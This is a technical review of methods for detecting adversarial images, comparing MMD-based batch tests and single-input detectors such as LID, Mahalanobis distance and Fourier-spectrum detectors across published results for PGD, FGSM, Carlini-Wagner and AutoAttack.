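MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and MMD-DUAL each use several kernels. Narrow kernels respond to small local differences and broad kernels to shifts of the whole distribution, and a defender rarely knows in advance which kind of difference will matter.

MMDAgg runs a separate test for each kernel and raises the alarm if any test exceeds a cut-off (*Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, 2023). This cut-off has to be stricter than usual, because two independent tests at 5% each would together raise a false alarm 9.75% of the time.

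MMD-FUSE merges the values before testing. *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) gives the basic formula as

FUSE = (1/λ) · log( average over kernels of exp(λ · MMD²) )

This is close to the plain average when λ is small and approaches the largest value as λ grows. If two kernels give MMD² values of 0.01 and 0.05 and λ is 100, the result is 0.043, well above their average of 0.03. A drawback of using the maximum itself is that it can only rise as kernels are added, whether or not they are relevant.

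Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025) observed in *DUAL* that combining the kernels with the largest statistics may mean combining several that are nearly the same. Their method, MMD-DUAL, therefore uses the covariance between the kernels' results to select kernels that are both powerful and different from one another. USAD combines statistics this way because, unlike the methods in MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE, this method can handle components as different as VD and PCD.

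MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE don't have to split the data into tuning and test portions (*Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, 2026). This is useful when a batch has only ten images. At that size, MMD-DUAL had the highest power of the MMD tests, more than twice that of SAMMD.

### Mixing in clean images

Zhou and colleagues then kept the batch at 50 images and replaced some of the PGD images with clean ones:

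| Test | 0% clean | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 0.828 | 0.620 | 0.344 | 0.196 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| MMDAgg | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.548 | 0.096 | 0.050 |
| MMD-FUSE | 0.908 | 0.682 | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| MMD-DUAL | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.806 | 0.274 | 0.068 | 0.040 |
| PCD | 0.996 | 0.952 | 0.356 | 0.142 | 0.066 | 0.056 |
| VD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.778 | 0.060 |
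| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.350 | 0.038 |

The last column shows results for batches of only clean images, so it gives the false-alarm rate. When 80% of the images are clean, SAMMD detects batches at only the false-alarm rate, while VD still detects 78% of them.

The table's rows for MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE look swapped. In the batch-size experiment, MMD-FUSE detected every undiluted batch of 50 and MMDAgg detected 91%, but the table has these figures the other way round. So the slower decline listed under MMDAgg probably belongs to MMD-FUSE.

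SAMMD's decline fits the sample-size rule well. Under that rule, detection depends on N · η² · Δ², with N = nm/(n + m), so diluting a batch has the same effect as shrinking it. If the test used 100 reference images, as several of the other runs did, a batch of 50 with 20% clean images should be about as hard to detect as an undiluted batch of 27. Judging by the batch-size table, its power should be about 0.60, and the measured power is 0.620. With 40% clean images, the equivalent batch has 14 images and an expected power of 0.37, compared with a measured 0.344. PCD follows the rule less closely. With 40% clean images, the same calculation gives an expected power of about 0.62, but the measured power is only 0.356.

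VD holds up much better, probably because a mixture of two separate groups is more spread out than either group's own spread would suggest. Suppose the attack raises the spread V by 0.1 and the MMD² between clean and adversarial features is 0.2. The difference in spread between the batch and the reference set is then η · (0.1 + (1 − η) · 0.2):

| Adversarial share η | Difference in spread | MMD as a share of its undiluted value |
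|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.052 | 20% |

In this example, replacing half the batch with clean images does not reduce VD but halves the MMD. Zhou and colleagues found higher feature variance in adversarial batches than in clean ones, but they did not report the two quantities for this experiment, so the explanation is a conjecture. It also fails for an attack that packs the features more tightly.

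USAD does worse than VD alone once most of the batch is clean. When 80% of the batch is clean, USAD has a power of 0.350 and VD has a power of 0.778. PCD has almost no signal left at that point and adds mainly noise. A defender who expects heavily diluted PGD attacks on this network would do better with VD alone.

### A few adversarial images in a large batch

If only a small share of the incoming images is adversarial, the defender can collect more of them before testing. Zhou and colleagues tried this with PGD at 8/255, using 100 reference images throughout:

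| Incoming images | N | USAD, 10% adversarial | USAD, 5% | MMD-DUAL, 10% | SAMMD, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.3 | 0.650 | 0.150 | 0.189 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.839 | 0.273 | 0.311 | 0.056 |
| 200 | 66.7 | 0.889 | 0.319 | 0.378 | 0.067 |
| 500 | 83.3 | 0.928 | 0.366 | 0.511 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 90.9 | 0.961 | 0.396 | 0.578 | 0.056 |

USAD's power at 10% contamination rises by 0.189 when the batch grows from 50 to 100 images, but only by 0.033 when it grows from 500 to 1,000. The size of the reference set limits the gain. Both the reference set and the batch have sampling error, and the variance of the difference between them is roughly proportional to 1/n + 1/m, where n is the number of reference images and m is the number of incoming images. With 100 reference images, 1/n stays at 0.010 whatever the batch size. Going from 50 to 100 incoming images therefore lowers the sum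 by a third, from 0.030 to 0.020, while going from 500 to 1,000 lowers it only from 0.012 to 0.011.

The rule also explains why 5% contamination in 1,000 images is harder to detect than 10% in 50. Halving η requires four times the N, so matching the smaller batch's power of 0.650 would take an N of about 133, which is impossible with 100 reference images. Using 267 reference images and 267 incoming ones would make N large enough, with only about half as many images in total as the 1,100 in the largest test. The rule applies to VD and PCD separately, so for USAD this is an estimate.

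The first figure in the 5% column is slightly too low for a fair comparison because those batches of 50 images were only 4% adversarial. Five per cent of 50 is 2.5, and Zhou and colleagues rounded down to two.

SAMMD does not improve with larger batches. At 10% contamination, η² is 0.01, so even 1,000 incoming images give N · η² = 0.9, about what a single image would give in an undiluted test. MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE also stay near the false-alarm rate, between 0.038 and 0.072. USAD reaches 0.961 with the same N and η, so the difference Δ it measures must be much larger.

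At 2% contamination, or 20 adversarial images in a batch of 1,000, USAD detects only 11% of batches. Based on the rule, a power of 0.650 would require about 1,700 images on each side. False alarms also become a serious problem when attacks are this rare.

### Attacks made on another network

An attacker without access to the defender's network can make adversarial images on a substitute network and hope that they also fool the defender's. In 2021, Gao and colleagues tested SAMMD in this setting with a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34, making PGD images at 8/255 on one and taking features from the other. It still worked well, which they attributed to the tendency of adversarial images to transfer between networks.

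Zhou and colleagues used a smaller budget, 4/255, and networks that differ more. They attacked two WideResNets and a Swin transformer, which processes an image in shifting windows, and always took the features from a ResNet-18. The table includes attacks on the ResNet-18 itself for comparison.

| Attacked network | Test | AutoAttack | BIM | CW | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | SAMMD | 0.995 | 0.689 | 0.434 | 0.610 | 0.562 |
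| | MMDAgg | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.788 | 0.582 | 0.871 |
| WideResNet-28 | SAMMD | 0.387 | 0.193 | 0.227 | 0.769 | 0.319 |
| | MMDAgg | 0.459 | 0.245 | 0.295 | 0.812 | 0.522 |
| WideResNet-70 | SAMMD | 0.398 | 0.207 | 0.227 | 0.792 | 0.199 |
| | MMDAgg | 0.524 | 0.289 | 0.352 | 0.764 | 0.324 |
| Swin | SAMMD | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.279 | 0.600 | 0.403 |
| | MMDAgg | 0.630 | 0.535 | 0.515 | 0.730 | 0.420 |

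When the attacker uses either of the two WideResNets or Swin instead of the ResNet-18, SAMMD's power against AutoAttack falls from 0.995 to between 0.365 and 0.398. Its power against FGSM rises for both WideResNets and hardly changes for Swin. The difference between attacks is even clearer with MMDAgg, for which FGSM is the hardest attack to detect when made on the ResNet-18 and the easiest when made on any of the other three networks.

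The WideResNets may produce different adversarial images, but the choice of features seems to matter too. Zhou and colleagues also tested attacks on those two networks with features from the attacked network itself. With WideResNet-70's own features, SAMMD detects AutoAttack in 94% of batches and FGSM in 50%. With ResNet-18 features, it detects AutoAttack in 40% and FGSM in 79%. The two experiments may not have used exactly the same images.

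A likely reason is that AutoAttack and the other iterative attacks fit their perturbations closely to one network. They recompute the gradient after every step, so they can exploit details of that network's weights that another network does not share. FGSM uses a single gradient and changes every pixel value by the full budget, so a larger share of its effect may carry over to another network. For example, AutoAttack might move the attacked network's features by 10 units and FGSM might move them by 5. If 8 of AutoAttack's units and 1 of FGSM's depend on details specific to that network, and only the rest carries over, the second network's features move by 2 units under AutoAttack and by 4 under FGSM.

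Zhou and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggest more generally that MMD may be too sensitive to how an attacker generates the images. Measuring how far each attack moves the ResNet-18's features would help show whether the first explanation is right.

Attacks made on another network are harder for SAMMD to detect, but not for every test. PCD and USAD detect every batch in this experiment, whichever network the attacker used, and VD detects at least 99.3% of the transferred batches. MMD-DUAL also does fairly well, with a lowest power of 0.764. For some attacks, using features from another network even improves detection. PCD detects 61% of batches of BIM images made on WideResNet-28 when it uses that network's own features, and all of them when it uses features from the ResNet-18.

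Selection may explain part of this, as it may for weak attacks at small budgets. The attacker in the transfer experiment optimised against another network, but Zhou and colleagues call the ResNet-18 the threat model, so they may have kept only images that fooled it. Many of these images may have been close to its decision boundary before the attack. Transferred images that fail to fool the ResNet-18 could be much harder to detect, but they would do less harm.

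### Which conditions change the order of the attacks

Of the three conditions, only the change of network has been shown to reorder the attacks. Zhou and colleagues varied batch size and dilution only for PGD, so their results can't show whether either affects the order. The sample-size rule suggests that changing the batch size would make all the attacks easier or harder to detect without reordering them, because it changes N by the same factor for each. The same holds for dilution when the test is PCD or uses MMD with a fixed kernel.

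Dilution can change which attacks VD detects more easily, because mixing in clean images can preserve the signal from an attack that spreads the features out but cancel the signal from an attack that packs them more tightly. VD may therefore detect two attacks about equally well in undiluted batches, but one much better than the other when half of each batch is clean.

Large batches can also hide which attacks are easier to detect. At 8/255, for example, PCD, VD and USAD detected every undiluted batch of 50 images on the ResNet-18. Batches of five or ten might reveal differences between the attacks.

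## Early single-input detectors against FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers proposed several single-input detectors and reported results separately for each attack. The attack that was hardest to detect varied between comparisons. On CIFAR-10, detection scores were lowest for the minimum-norm attacks DeepFool and CW in one influential comparison, but lowest for FGSM in two earlier ones.

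### Kernel density and dropout uncertainty

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, combined two scores. Kernel density measures how close an image's features lie to those of training images with the label that the network predicts:

KD(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

The sum runs over the training images xᵢ of the predicted class, and φ gives the features of the last hidden layer. An adversarial image classified as a dog gets a low density if its features lie far from those of all the training images of dogs.

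Density can miss an adversarial image whose features are close to those of real dog images, so Feinman and colleagues added dropout uncertainty. Dropout switches off a random subset of hidden units, normally only during training. They left it on, ran each image through the network 50 times and measured how much the predicted probabilities varied. If the probability of "dog" is 0.9 in half of the runs and 0.1 in the other half, its variance is 0.16. If the probability stays between 0.98 and 1, the variance is almost zero. They then used a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each score, to estimate how likely the image is to be adversarial.

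They ran BIM in two versions. One stops as soon as the label changes, and the other continues for a fixed number of steps, well past the boundary. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty was higher than for the original photograph in 83% of the early-stopped images but only 4% of the full-run images. Density was lower in 76% and 99%, respectively. The full run therefore produces images that the network classifies with little uncertainty, although their features lie where few training images do. This suggests that BIM overshoots the clean clusters on this network. If so, an MMD test should also detect it.

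### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, argued that density overlooks how an image's neighbours are arranged. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many directions the data spread in around a point. In m dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as the m-th power of its radius, so when m is large, most neighbours lie near the outer edge of the neighbourhood. The estimate uses the distances r₁ to r_k from the image to its k nearest neighbours:

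LID(x) = −( (1/k) · Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k) )⁻¹

The estimate is 1.7 for four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 12.5 for four neighbours at distances 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4.

Ma and colleagues expected high values for adversarial images. Natural images vary in relatively few directions, whereas an attack can change every pixel value, and the neighbours of an adversarial image probably come from more than one class. For each image, their detector works as follows:

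1. Draw 100 clean training images at random.
2. At each layer, measure the distances from the image's activations to the nearest 20 of them.
3. Compute one LID value per layer.
4. Pass all the values to a logistic regression.

On their CIFAR-10 network, Carlini-Wagner images could be distinguished from clean ones only in the last, fully connected layers, and most clearly in the output layer.

Both groups also treated images with random noise as non-adversarial and matched the size of the noise to that of the attack, so a detector could not succeed by flagging every disturbed image.

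### Mahalanobis distance to class means

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average. They compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, and score an image by

M(x) = max over c of −(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

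A low score means that the image is far from every class. The inverse covariance scales the distance relative to the usual variation in each direction. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 in the first adds 0.25 to the squared distance, while the same deviation in the second adds 25.

The theoretical motive for this distance is that if the features of every class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the form that a standard classifier's output layer computes. On CIFAR-10, assigning each image to the nearest class average by this distance gave a ResNet-34 94.1% accuracy, compared with 93.6% from its own output layer.

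To improve the score, the detector first changes each pixel value slightly in the direction that raises M, which tends to widen the gap between normal and abnormal images. It also computes the score at the end of every block of layers and learns a weight for each block by logistic regression.

### Log-odds under noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, added noise to the image and measured which way the logits moved. If the network predicts class y, the log-odds of another class z are the difference between their logits, Z_z − Z_y. The detector averages the change in this difference over many noisy copies, then subtracts the mean change for clean images and divides by the standard deviation of that change. It flags the image as adversarial if the result exceeds a threshold for any class z.

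For example, suppose an attacker has altered a cat image so that the classifier labels it "dog", with a cat-minus-dog difference of −3.0. If adding noise raises the average difference to −1.8, the change is 1.2. If clean dog images show an average change of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standardised score is (1.2 − 0.1) / 0.3 ≈ 3.7. A consistent drift towards "cat" is enough for detection, even if the noise doesn't change the label.

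Sensitivity to random noise is a different signal from closeness to the decision boundary. Roth and colleagues found that PGD images were farther from the nearest boundary than natural images, with an average ℓ2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. They concluded that the attack finds a narrow cone of misclassified images surrounded by the original class, so random noise partly undoes the change.

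They published detection rates at fixed thresholds for the different attacks. These are the results for a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network:

| Attack | Clean images flagged | Attacked images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget | 1.0% | 96.1% |
| CW, ℓ2 | 4.8% | 91.6% |

The detector caught CW attacks least often, even though it raised more false alarms in that experiment. Roth and colleagues had calibrated it on ℓ∞ attacks and thought that calibrating it on ℓ2 attacks would probably help. Varying the number of PGD steps between 10 and 1,000 hardly affected detection, but detection improved as the perturbation budget grew.

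Huang, Wang and Wang (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Detection by Random Perturbations*, also used noise but did report AUROC. Their detector makes many noisy copies of an input and measures the fractional drop in the predicted class's probability for each copy. It then gives 17 quantiles of these drops to a trained classifier. This score responds more directly to a nearby decision boundary than Roth and colleagues' score does.

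### Do the minimum-norm attacks score lowest?

The table gives each detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 after training on the attack it had to detect. Where BIM has two values, the first is for the version that stops early and the second is for the full run. Lee and colleagues replaced dropout uncertainty with the network's highest class probability. In their DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.

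| Detector | Source and network | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and dropout | Feinman and colleagues, 12-layer | 0.722 | 0.811 / 0.954 | – | 0.922 |
| Density and dropout | Ma and colleagues, 12-layer | 0.704 | 0.813 / 0.989 | – | 0.938 |
| LID | Ma and colleagues, 12-layer | 0.824 | 0.825 / 0.998 | – | 0.989 |
| Density and confidence | Lee and colleagues, DenseNet | 0.860 | 0.968 | 0.681 | 0.587 |
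| Density and confidence | Lee and colleagues, ResNet | 0.812 | 0.823 | 0.811 | 0.559 |
| LID | Lee and colleagues, DenseNet | 0.982 | 0.997 | 0.851 | 0.801 |
| LID | Lee and colleagues, ResNet | 0.997 | 0.963 | 0.885 | 0.822 |
| Mahalanobis | Lee and colleagues, DenseNet | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.834 | 0.873 |
| Mahalanobis | Lee and colleagues, ResNet | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.916 | 0.958 |
| Probability under noise | Huang and colleagues, ResNet | – | 0.928 | 0.984 | 0.957 |

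In every row of Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the two lowest detection scores are for the minimum-norm attacks, DeepFool and CW, though in one row the margin is only 0.001. The score for the harder of these two is lower than the score for the harder of FGSM and BIM by about 0.25 to 0.27 with density, 0.14 to 0.18 with LID and 0.08 to 0.16 with Mahalanobis distance. CW is the hardest attack to detect with density and LID, and DeepFool is the hardest with Mahalanobis distance.

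The pattern does not hold for every dataset in the same paper. On SVHN, BIM is the hardest attack for the density detector on both networks. The detector's AUROC on the ResNet is 0.662 for BIM and 0.897 for DeepFool.

The order of difficulty reverses in Feinman and colleagues' and Ma and colleagues' results, where FGSM is the hardest attack to detect on CIFAR-10. The two LID results are especially hard to reconcile. Ma and colleagues report 0.824 for FGSM and 0.989 for CW, while Lee and colleagues report 0.997 for FGSM and 0.822 for CW on a ResNet, using the same detector and dataset. The two studies used different networks and different programs to generate the attacks. Lee and colleagues also define CW with a general classification loss instead of the margin with κ. If their program followed that formula, nothing in the loss would have stopped the attack at the boundary.

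The noisy images may have made FGSM harder to detect in the two earlier studies. FGSM's perturbation was large, so the detector had to distinguish it from equally strong random noise. In Ma and colleagues' study, the noise matched to the CW perturbation was almost invisible. Noisy images can't be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues also trained their detector on them.

Detectors that disturb the image tend to work better on minimum-norm attacks, as the boundary argument predicts. Huang and colleagues' detector scores higher on DeepFool and CW than on BIM. Roth and colleagues note that feature squeezing, which compares the predictions for an image and a simplified copy, caught all CW images on CIFAR-10 but only 55% of ℓ∞-PGD images, with fewer than 5% false alarms in both cases. Their own detector is an exception, probably because it measures a drift in the logits that does not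 require a nearby boundary.

Lee and colleagues' introduction gives 95.8% as the share of Carlini-Wagner images detected on the ResNet at a 5% false-alarm rate, but their results table gives 95.84% as the AUROC.

### How large the perturbations were

The attacks in these tables had very different sizes:

| Source | Measure | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | mean ℓ2 | 2.74 | 0.48 / 2.14 | – | 2.70 |
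| Ma and colleagues | mean ℓ2 | 2.74 | 0.48 / 3.39 | – | 0.37 |
| Lee and colleagues, DenseNet | mean ℓ∞ | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Lee and colleagues, ResNet | mean ℓ∞ | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

An ℓ2 size of 2.74 corresponds to changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 13/255. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, FGSM's perturbation was more than seven times as large as CW's, yet LID detected CW far more reliably. Feinman and colleagues' CW experiments did not test small ℓ2 perturbations, because they used the ℓ0 version of the attack, which limits the number of changed pixels, and its perturbations had nearly the same ℓ2 size as FGSM's.

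Stopping at the boundary doesn't explain Ma and colleagues' results either. LID's AUROC is 0.825 for early-stopped BIM and 0.989 for CW, though both attacks stop soon after the label changes and have similar ℓ2 sizes (0.48 and 0.37).

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the largest change to any value (the ℓ∞ size) was three to four times as large for FGSM as for CW, so the lower scores for CW may partly reflect its smaller changes. Lee and colleagues do not state the scale of the pixel values. If the values run from 0 to 1, FGSM's largest change of 0.25 on the ResNet equals 64/255. If they first divided the values by a standard deviation of about 0.2, as is common, the same change equals about 13/255. DeepFool has a larger ℓ∞ size than FGSM, but its ℓ2 size could still be much smaller because DeepFool can concentrate its change on a few values.

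Huang and colleagues had the opposite imbalance, with smaller perturbations for BIM than for CW in the experiments for which they list sizes. BIM had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level. That allows an ℓ2 size of at most 0.055, compared with 0.29 for their CW perturbations. They used only successful attacks, so their BIM examples probably came from images that were already close to a decision boundary.

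### Training on FGSM and testing on other attacks

A defender may not know which attack to expect but can easily generate FGSM images. Lee and colleagues therefore retrained their detectors with FGSM as the only attack. Each cell gives two AUROCs on CIFAR-10, the first after training on the tested attack and the second after training on FGSM.

| Detector and network | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
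| Density and confidence, DenseNet | 0.968 → 0.031 | 0.681 → 0.683 | 0.587 → 0.532 |
| Density and confidence, ResNet | 0.823 → 0.162 | 0.811 → 0.768 | 0.559 → 0.563 |
| LID, DenseNet | 0.997 → 0.946 | 0.851 → 0.709 | 0.801 → 0.715 |
| LID, ResNet | 0.963 → 0.954 | 0.885 → 0.719 | 0.822 → 0.775 |
| Mahalanobis, DenseNet | 0.998 → 0.995 | 0.834 → 0.834 | 0.873 → 0.880 |
| Mahalanobis, ResNet | 0.996 → 0.989 | 0.916 → 0.781 | 0.958 → 0.939 |

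When the detectors are trained on FGSM, Mahalanobis distance transfers best to other attacks, although its score falls by 0.135 against DeepFool on the ResNet. LID still detects BIM well, but its score falls by between 0.05 and 0.17 against the minimum-norm attacks, which widens the gap between its results on fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks.

An AUROC of 0.031 means the detector ranks nearly every BIM image as less suspicious than a clean one. The feature still separates the two, since reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.969, almost the same as after training on BIM. Ma and colleagues found the same reversal with dropout uncertainty, whose AUROC against the full run of BIM was 0.973 after training on BIM and 0.027 after training on FGSM. FGSM images make the network less certain than clean images do, so a detector trained on them learns to flag uncertainty and then ranks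 images from the full run of BIM as less suspicious, because they make the network more certain.

The other detectors in Ma and colleagues' study transferred well. LID trained on FGSM had an AUROC of 0.916 against the full run of BIM and 0.933 against CW, both higher than its 0.824 against FGSM. Huang and colleagues trained their detector on BIM and caught 95% of CW images at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 98.7% after training on CW.

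### What later tests found

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner retested ten detectors, including Feinman and colleagues' two scores. Six were much less effective than their inventors had believed, even against an attacker who did not know about the detector. All ten failed against attacks designed to evade them. Dropout uncertainty was the most resistant, according to Roth and colleagues, but a Carlini-Wagner attack adapted to it still evaded detection on 98% of CIFAR-10 images.

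Some detectors did well only on simple images. Carlini and Wagner retrained a network with an extra class for adversarial examples, as Grosse and colleagues had proposed, and it caught 98.5% of Carlini-Wagner images on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it caught 70% but also flagged 40% of clean images.

For LID, the weakness was CW's confidence parameter κ. Ma and colleagues had used κ = 0. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, raised it on the same CIFAR-10 network and retrained the detector for each value:

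| κ | AUROC | CW images detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.991 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.939 | 65% |
| 20 | 0.832 | 43% |
| 30 | 0.829 | 43% |
| 40 | 0.829 | 40% |

Training on all five values together did not help, and it lowered the AUROC at κ = 0 to 0.842. Detection probably declines as κ rises because an image just past the boundary has neighbours from several classes, while one further inside has neighbours mostly from the wrong class. LID detects the full run of BIM almost perfectly, perhaps because the attack moves images so far that they leave the clean clusters altogether. If so, LID is weakest against attacks that move images well past the boundary but not out of the clusters. Lee and colleagues' lower LID scores for CW would fit this explanation if their version of the attack also went well past the boundary.

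A higher κ also weakened Huang and colleagues' detector, but less. When they raised the network's average confidence in the wrong label from 0.73 to 0.97, the detection rate fell from 95% to 83.7%.

Lu and colleagues also tried EAD, an extension of CW that adds an ℓ1 penalty. With κ = 0, LID's AUROC was 0.991 against CW but 0.822 or 0.939 against EAD, depending on how the attacker chose among successful images. The same detector can therefore be much better at finding one perturbation-minimising attack than another.

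LID also did poorly on attacks made on another network, but the published detection rates include images that didn't fool the classifier. For CW at κ = 40, Lu and colleagues report that LID detected 17.7% of transferred CIFAR-10 images. The classifier still labelled 84% of those images correctly. Their figures imply that LID caught about 38% of the images that did fool the classifier.

Roth and colleagues tested their log-odds detector against a version of PGD adapted to the detector's noise and still caught 71% to 81% of adversarial images, with 3% to 5% false alarms. Later in 2019, *Are Odds Really Odd?* presented a way to bypass the detector. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that PGD with a custom objective revealed flaws in it. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) proposed combining two checks, one for how the prediction changes under noise and one for how many gradient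 steps are needed to change the label. An adversarial image that passes one check, because it lies either deep inside the wrong class or close to its boundary, should fail the other.

Mahalanobis distance is still used. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls it a standard score for detecting adversarial examples and applies it to language models' internal activations to flag prompts written to get around the models' safety training.

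## Later single-input detectors, AutoAttack and unseen attacks

AutoAttack became the usual way to evaluate robust classifiers after *RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public ranking based on it. The most commonly reported version uses CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Single-input detectors trained in this setting catch nearly every attacked image. At smaller budgets, many of them raise far more false alarms, and a detector trained on one attack often has the wrong threshold for another.

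### Fourier spectra of pixels and feature maps

A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves represent broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves represent fine detail. Over many images, an attack's changes add energy at particular frequencies, even though they look random from pixel to pixel.

*SpectralDefense* (2021) introduced two detectors based on this effect. One uses the image itself, and the other uses feature maps, the grids of activations that a convolutional layer produces. Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, applied simplified versions of both to AutoAttack:

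1. Compute the Fourier transform of each colour channel, or of feature maps from selected layers.
2. Keep the strength of each wave and discard its phase, which records where its peaks lie.
3. Train a logistic regression or a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to separate clean from attacked images.

For AutoAttack at 8/255, they report detection rates of 100% on CIFAR-10 with either version, and on ImageNet 99.3% with pixels and 98.7% with feature maps. These are shares of attacked images caught, and they leave out false alarms. The paper also gives F1, a score that combines misses and false alarms. If a test set has equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and the detector flags a share h of the attacked images and a share f of the clean ones, then

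F1 = 2h / (1 + h + f)

so h and F1 together determine f. Flagging every image gives an F1 of 0.67, and flagging half of them at random gives 0.50. Each cell below shows the share of AutoAttack images caught, followed by the false-alarm rate calculated this way.

| ε | CIFAR-10, pixels | CIFAR-10, feature maps | ImageNet, pixels | ImageNet, feature maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% / 4% | 100% / 2% | 99% / 29% | 99% / 5% |
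| 4/255 | 100% / 13% | 95% / 2% | 91% / 45% | 97% / 10% |
| 2/255 | 95% / 28% | 95% / 26% | 72% / 67% | 83% / 19% |
| 1/255 | 77% / 41% | 63% / 38% | 56% / 55% | 69% / 35% |

On ImageNet at 8/255, the pixel detector catches 99.3% of attacked images but also flags 29% of clean ones, so it classifies only about 85% of all images correctly. At 1/255, it flags clean and attacked images about equally often. Using feature maps instead of pixels works much better on ImageNet but has little advantage on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and below.

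A smaller budget also makes the attack less successful, though the effect is much weaker on ImageNet. At 1/255, AutoAttack fooled the CIFAR-10 network on 49.6% of images and the ImageNet network on 99.9%. When the budget fell from 8/255 to 1/255, the share of all images that both fooled the network and escaped the pixel detector rose from zero to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from under 1% to 44% on ImageNet.

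This method works best with early layers, which SAMMD does not use. Against AutoAttack's first component, APGD-CE, the CIFAR-10 detector had an F1 of 0.93 to 0.96 with feature maps from the early layers, but only 0.68 with the one from the last layer. Early feature maps keep the fine spatial detail that contains the perturbation's pattern, and later layers probably discard much of it.

### Which part of AutoAttack the detectors catch

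At 8/255, almost all the images in a standard AutoAttack batch on an undefended network should come from APGD-CE. Lorenz and colleagues also ran each of AutoAttack's component attacks on every image. The table gives F1 scores at 8/255 for the detectors that use logistic regression.

| Dataset | Detector | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | Targeted FAB | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fourier, pixels | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
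| | Fourier, feature maps | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| | LID | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| | Mahalanobis | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| ImageNet | Fourier, pixels | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| | Fourier, feature maps | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| | LID | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| | Mahalanobis | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

Both Fourier detectors are close to chance on FAB, AutoAttack's minimum-norm attack, even though the networks and the nominal budget are the same. Most FAB perturbations are probably far smaller than 8/255. A 100% detection rate against "AutoAttack" is therefore almost no evidence that a detector works on FAB.

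### Is AutoAttack too easy to detect?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argued that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images so strongly that even a simple detector would stop it. They compared it with five other attacks, using the same Fourier detectors. These are the shares caught and the calculated false-alarm rates on CIFAR-10 with a random forest:

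| Attack | Pixels | Feature maps |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% / 5% | 100% / 4% |
| BIM | 100% / 9% | 99% / 7% |
| PGD | 100% / 10% | 100% / 9% |
| AutoAttack | 100% / 8% | 100% / 6% |
| DeepFool | 47% / 42% | 53% / 50% |
| CW | 57% / 56% | 59% / 58% |

AutoAttack is about as easy to detect as FGSM, BIM and PGD. The detectors do much worse on minimum-norm attacks, where they hardly beat chance. The results support the criticism of the 8/255 budget more than any criticism of AutoAttack in particular.

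A detector with a low miss rate can still be useless. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the pixel detector missed only 10% of CW images, but its F1 of 0.64 implies that it also flagged about 90% of clean images. Lorenz and colleagues rank attacks by the share of images that fool the network and escape the detector. This measure ignores false alarms, so a detector that flagged every image would appear to stop every attack.

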